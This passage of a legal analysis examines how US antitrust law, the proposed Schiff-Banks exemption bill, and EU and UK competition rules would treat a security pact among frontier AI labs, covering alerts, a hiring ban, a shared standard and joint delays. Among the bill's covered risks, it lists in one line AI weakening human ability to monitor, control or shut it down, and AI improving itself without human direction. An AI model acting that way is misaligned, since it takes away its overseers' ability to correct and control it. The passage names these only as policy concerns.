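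Public supervision also changes the antitrust analysis. The New York Stock Exchange lost *Silver* in 1963 partly because the SEC had no power to review the Exchange's decision to cut off a broker. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), investors challenged its members' fixed commissions. The Supreme Court held that the commissions were immune from antitrust law because Congress had put them under the SEC's active supervision. This protection is strong, since it covered price fixing, which is ordinarily the clearest violation of section 1.

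The supervision has to be real. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body. An AI version of clause 3 might therefore need a public agency to review an expulsion before it took effect.

A less reassuring example from Brookings is the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which it praises as enforceable and protective of the public. That code included the ban on competitive bidding that the Supreme Court struck down in 1978. Brookings does say that safety cooperation should not affect prices or output, which would rule out clause 4 unless Congress specifically authorised it.

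### The missing collaboration guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* explained how the Justice Department and the FTC judged joint projects. The agencies promised not to challenge most projects within "safety zones". One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

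Three leading labs would probably fall outside both zones. Their combined share of the frontier model market is likely well above 20 percent. If the United States has five frontier labs, as Baasch counted, a research project involving three of them would leave only two others. The guidelines were still useful to labs because they explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to limits a joint project needed.

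The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and did not replace them. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says their reasons included decades of newer case law and a concern that the guidelines created safe harbors with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes". The agencies also complained that the guidelines did not address AI, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. The agencies left their 2014 statement on cyber threats in force. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal.

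When the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026, several groups proposed protections that labs could use. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, wants a safe harbor for both AI security and AI safety. It argues that the 2014 statement deals mainly with technical details such as internet addresses and gives too little guidance on newer problems such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. ICLE asked the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone and add a 25 percent zone for research, neither of which would help three labs with most of the market. It also asked for favorable treatment of open, non-discriminatory schemes that certify workers. A security credential that each lab could accept or ignore would carry much less antitrust risk than a joint hiring ban.

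Antitrust practitioners want safe harbors back for a more practical reason. In July, one expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) called clear limits "very helpful in counseling clients". The agencies were still revising the guidelines that month, and new ones do not seem to have appeared. Another Chamber panel was still asking for guidance on AI in November.

### What the Schiff-Banks bill would cover

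The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would give labs a real exemption. Its sponsors are Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would protect two kinds of conduct, sharing information or assistance and jointly delaying AI, if the labs were trying to reduce at least one of six risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company that one of them controls, steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
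2. AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
4. AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve without human direction, in a way that could lead to any of these harms.
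6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that could lead to any of these harms or that benefits one of the four countries.

The exemption takes its definition of antitrust laws from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That definition includes state laws, so a lab that qualified would have a defence against a state attorney general as well as the Justice Department. The exemption has no expiry date, so labs would not face the repeated lapses of the 2015 Act, but it would also not get the regular review that the Antitrust Modernization Commission recommended.

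### Whether insider theft is a covered risk

The bill clearly covers an insider who sells model weights to the Chinese government. A theft that involves no foreign state could still qualify under the sixth risk, because the bill's definition of unauthorised access includes copying model weights or other non-public information about a model, but the labs would have to show that the theft created a substantial risk of one of the other harms.

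Suppose an engineer copies a Lab A model that can design biological weapons and plans to sell it to criminals in the United States. That theft qualifies under the bill because of what the buyers could do with the model. If the engineer instead takes a method for training customer-service chatbots to an American start-up, that is ordinary trade-secret theft, which the bill does not cover. Most often, Lab A finds files on a personal drive and does not yet know why the engineer copied them. The bill covers efforts to investigate a risk, so Lab A could probably warn the other labs if the stolen model was dangerous enough.

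The Schiff-Banks bill covers unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access, so labs have a strong argument that it applies to an insider who misuses a model he was allowed to use. A defence lawyer might still object that the insider's access was authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument under a different statute, in the case of a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money in a database he was allowed to use. Congress could remove the doubt by adding employees who misuse permitted access to the definition.

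The bill might give an alert that names the engineer more protection than the 2015 Act does. It covers any information "relating to" a covered risk, and it doesn't list technical indicators or require labs to remove personal details. A lab that receives the alert must use it for security and have reasonable controls on other uses. Lab B's security team could use the engineer's name to decide who may handle model weights, but its recruiters could not use the alert to offer the engineer less money. The exemption covers only antitrust claims, so a false accusation could still lead to a defamation suit.

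### Why a hiring ban gets no cover

The bill's protection for sharing information would not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising a market, "boycotting", or exchanging prices or costs. Labs B and C could therefore receive a warning about an engineer, but the bill would not protect an agreement with Lab A that none of them would hire that person. An engineer who sued over clause 2 could still use the same boycott cases.

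The bill's ban on boycotts limits the protection for sharing information but does not mention the separate protection for delays. The labs might try to use that second protection by arguing that keeping a thief out of their training teams "limits" the development of AI. This argument is weak, because they could still build and release whatever they liked with other staff, and courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. A one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists boycotts among the conduct the bill does not protect, without distinguishing between the two protections.

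Clause 3 also conflicts with the ban on boycotts. The labs could share security advice and help test one another's defences. The protection for sharing information would not cover them if they jointly cut off Lab C's alerts to punish it for failing an audit. The protection for delays might cover an agreement not to train a dangerous model until its security is good enough, because that agreement limits development directly.

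### Delays, notice and the exclusive purpose test

The protection for delays is much more generous than anything in existing law. It would let competitors agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for an answer.

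One notice when the labs signed the example pact would probably not be enough, because nobody could yet describe the specific risk behind a future hold-back. The labs would need a new notice each time clause 4 took effect, but preparing it need not take long. For example, Lab A could report that an intruder had exploited a named flaw, that the flaw exposed models capable of designing cyberattacks, and that all three labs would delay those models for 14 days.

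The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Secrecy keeps details of an unrepaired flaw from attackers, but customers might not know that competitors had agreed to make them wait. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay, so it falls short of the transparent, time-limited process that Felstead wants. Congress could require a short public summary and an automatic end date without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

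To qualify, the labs must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing covered risks, though the bill allows other purposes to make up an "insubstantial part" of the action. If Lab C's product chief wrote that a security delay would "also give us time to catch up with Lab A", that message alone might not defeat the exemption, provided the security team had already chosen the delay for good reasons. The exemption should fail if the labs extended the delay by a month so that Lab C could finish its product.

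Clause 4 as written would be hard to justify under this test, because it delays Lab C's model even when Lab C has no security problem. The labs would have to prove that the delay was meant to encourage honest reporting, not to protect Lab A's sales. A version that delayed only the models affected by the flaw would be much easier to justify.

### The burden of proof and injunctions

The labs would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for security. Because the exemption is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove, a judge usually could not dismiss a lawsuit on that ground at the start unless the complaint itself showed that the defence applied. Plaintiffs could therefore often demand the labs' internal messages about why they acted.

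This makes the bill less protective than it first appears for a lab that mainly fears the cost of being sued. The 2015 Act requires courts to dismiss certain claims promptly, but the Schiff-Banks bill has no such provision. A lab with good records might win early by asking the judge to rule on the defence first, though the judge could refuse. The burden of proof gives plaintiffs a fair chance to expose a cartel presented as a security programme, and it gives honest labs a reason to record their decisions as they make them.

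The Justice Department could also win a court injunction against unlawful conduct if the labs failed to prove their defence. Even if they proved it, the department could stop them by showing that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The department might make that argument against a six-month pause by American labs. Meserole testified that foreign models were about four to six months behind, so the pause could eliminate the entire American lead.

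An administration that opposes a slowdown could use that power to challenge it in court, but private plaintiffs could not collect damages on the same ground. A lab that proved its defence could still have to restart development, but it would not owe subscribers damages for the delay.

### Progress in Congress

The U.S. Senate received the bill as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026. A companion bill in the U.S. House, H.R. 9914, has nine sponsors from both parties, including Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee the same day, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy listed no further action in August. Schiff's office lists Google, Encode AI and the Law Reform Institute among the bill's supporters. Google is also a defendant in *Buist*. An exemption would help Google in that case if it covered past conduct, but the bill does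 not say that it does.

Senators also tried to use the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year, before negotiations. Neither S. 5105 nor H.R. 9914 appears to have become law. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Schiff's party will then control both houses, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

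### What a legal mandate would change

A law requiring each lab to meet a security standard would remove most of the antitrust problem, because labs that only obey the law have not made an agreement. A plaintiff also could not use the labs' identical conduct as evidence of conspiracy if the law required it.

Three bills in Congress take roughly this approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsors the House exemption bill, has introduced another of the three, the FRONTIER Act. A legislator can reasonably support both approaches, because an exemption would still help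 labs share warnings that the law did not require.

A mandate protects labs only for the conduct it requires. Suppose a regulator orders Lab A to hold back a model whose weights were stolen, and Labs B and C agree to hold back their models too. The order would protect Lab A's delay but not the agreement between Labs B and C, which the regulator did not require. Labs could also face antitrust liability if they agreed on the slowest timetable that would satisfy a new rule.

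Informal encouragement from officials gives companies much weaker antitrust protection than an order does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus petrol to support prices and argued that federal officials knew about the programme. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval from officials gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a specific way to get immunity and the companies had not used it. Three labs that slowed down together because a White House official privately urged them to would not be protected either.

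According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Each lab can hire an auditor on its own without antitrust risk. If all three agreed on one auditor and gave it power to delay their models, the deadline would not exempt that extra agreement from antitrust law.

### The pact under each form of protection

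Unless a table entry lists a change, it applies to the clauses as originally written. An agency's letter or guidelines protect the labs only from enforcement by that agency.

| Form of protection | Clause 1: alerts | Clause 2: hiring ban | Clause 3: common standard | Clause 4: hold-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Act and its 2004 extension | Partly, for technical findings from the facility | No | Partly, for the facility and for a separate, open standards body | No, because it restricts products |
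| Business review letter | Likely for technical alerts, less certain for names | Very unlikely | Possible with open membership and appeals | Unlikely |
| Section 708 agreement | Possible if the government sponsors it | Unlikely, because milder measures exist | Possible if the government sponsors it | Possible for a specific threat to national defense |
| Supervised self-regulation, after a new statute | Yes | Possible if a public agency reviews each ban | Yes, with public review of expulsions | Only if the statute authorises it |
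| New agency guidelines | Likely for technical alerts | Very unlikely | Likely for an open standard | Unlikely |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Yes, for the six covered risks | No | Partly, but not for cutting off alerts as a punishment | Partly, if each delay has prior notice and reduces a covered risk |
| Legal mandate | Yes, for reports the law requires | Yes, for bans the law requires | Yes, for standards the law requires | Yes, for delays the law requires |

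Miller is right that labs already have several ways to cooperate, but these suit the pact's testing facility and technical alerts far better than its penalties. The labs could start the facility and the alerts now, notify the agencies under the research statute, and ask for a business review of any alert that names a person. They would have to drop clause 2 or wait for a statute that gave a public authority control over the bans.

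### Why a US exemption stops at the border

An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe. Article 101, the EU's ban on collusion, applies to agreements that restrict competition in the EU even if companies make them elsewhere. Its examples of banned agreements include those that limit production or "technical development", so clause 4 would be an obvious target. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $2 billion for a lab with revenue of $20 billion.

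In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an American antitrust exemption protected exporters from European competition law. American pulp producers had formed an export association under a 1918 statute that exempts such groups from US antitrust law. The Commission had found that they and other foreign producers coordinated the prices they charged European buyers. The producers argued that Europe should respect American policy. The Court answered that the statute allowed export cartels but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both laws. Labs that delayed their European releases under the Schiff-Banks bill would face the same objection, because the bill permits delays without ordering them. They would have a better argument if American law required the delays.

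Article 101 allows an otherwise prohibited agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions, and leaves enough competition. Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, though the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors), a technical standard normally raises no concern if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, companies can get access on fair terms, and nobody has to follow it. Clause 3 does not meet these conditions because three labs wrote the standard privately and must follow it. A separate EU regulation on joint research exempts competitors only up to a combined market share of 25 percent and does not allow them to restrict output.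 The testing facility would probably exceed that share and need an individual assessment.

One safety argument could fare better under European law than under American law. The sustainability chapter of the EU guidelines allows companies to count benefits to society at large if the customers harmed by an agreement are largely among the people who benefit. The labs could argue that preventing an AI-designed epidemic protects their customers along with everyone else. They would still have to show that the benefits outweighed the harm to those customers, and that they could not get the same safety without an agreed delay.

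The EU already requires some of what the labs might want from a pact. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against security breaches. Each lab can meet these duties without an agreement with a competitor, and the Act does not require a shared list of engineers or a joint delay.

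The United Kingdom has a separate ban, in Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, with exceptions similar to Europe's and fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Since 2025 it has also covered agreements made abroad that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the UK. But British ministers can exclude an agreement from the ban by order if they find exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. In March 2020 they used this power to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. They could do the same for a security pact without an Act of Parliament, but the order would protect the labs only under British law.
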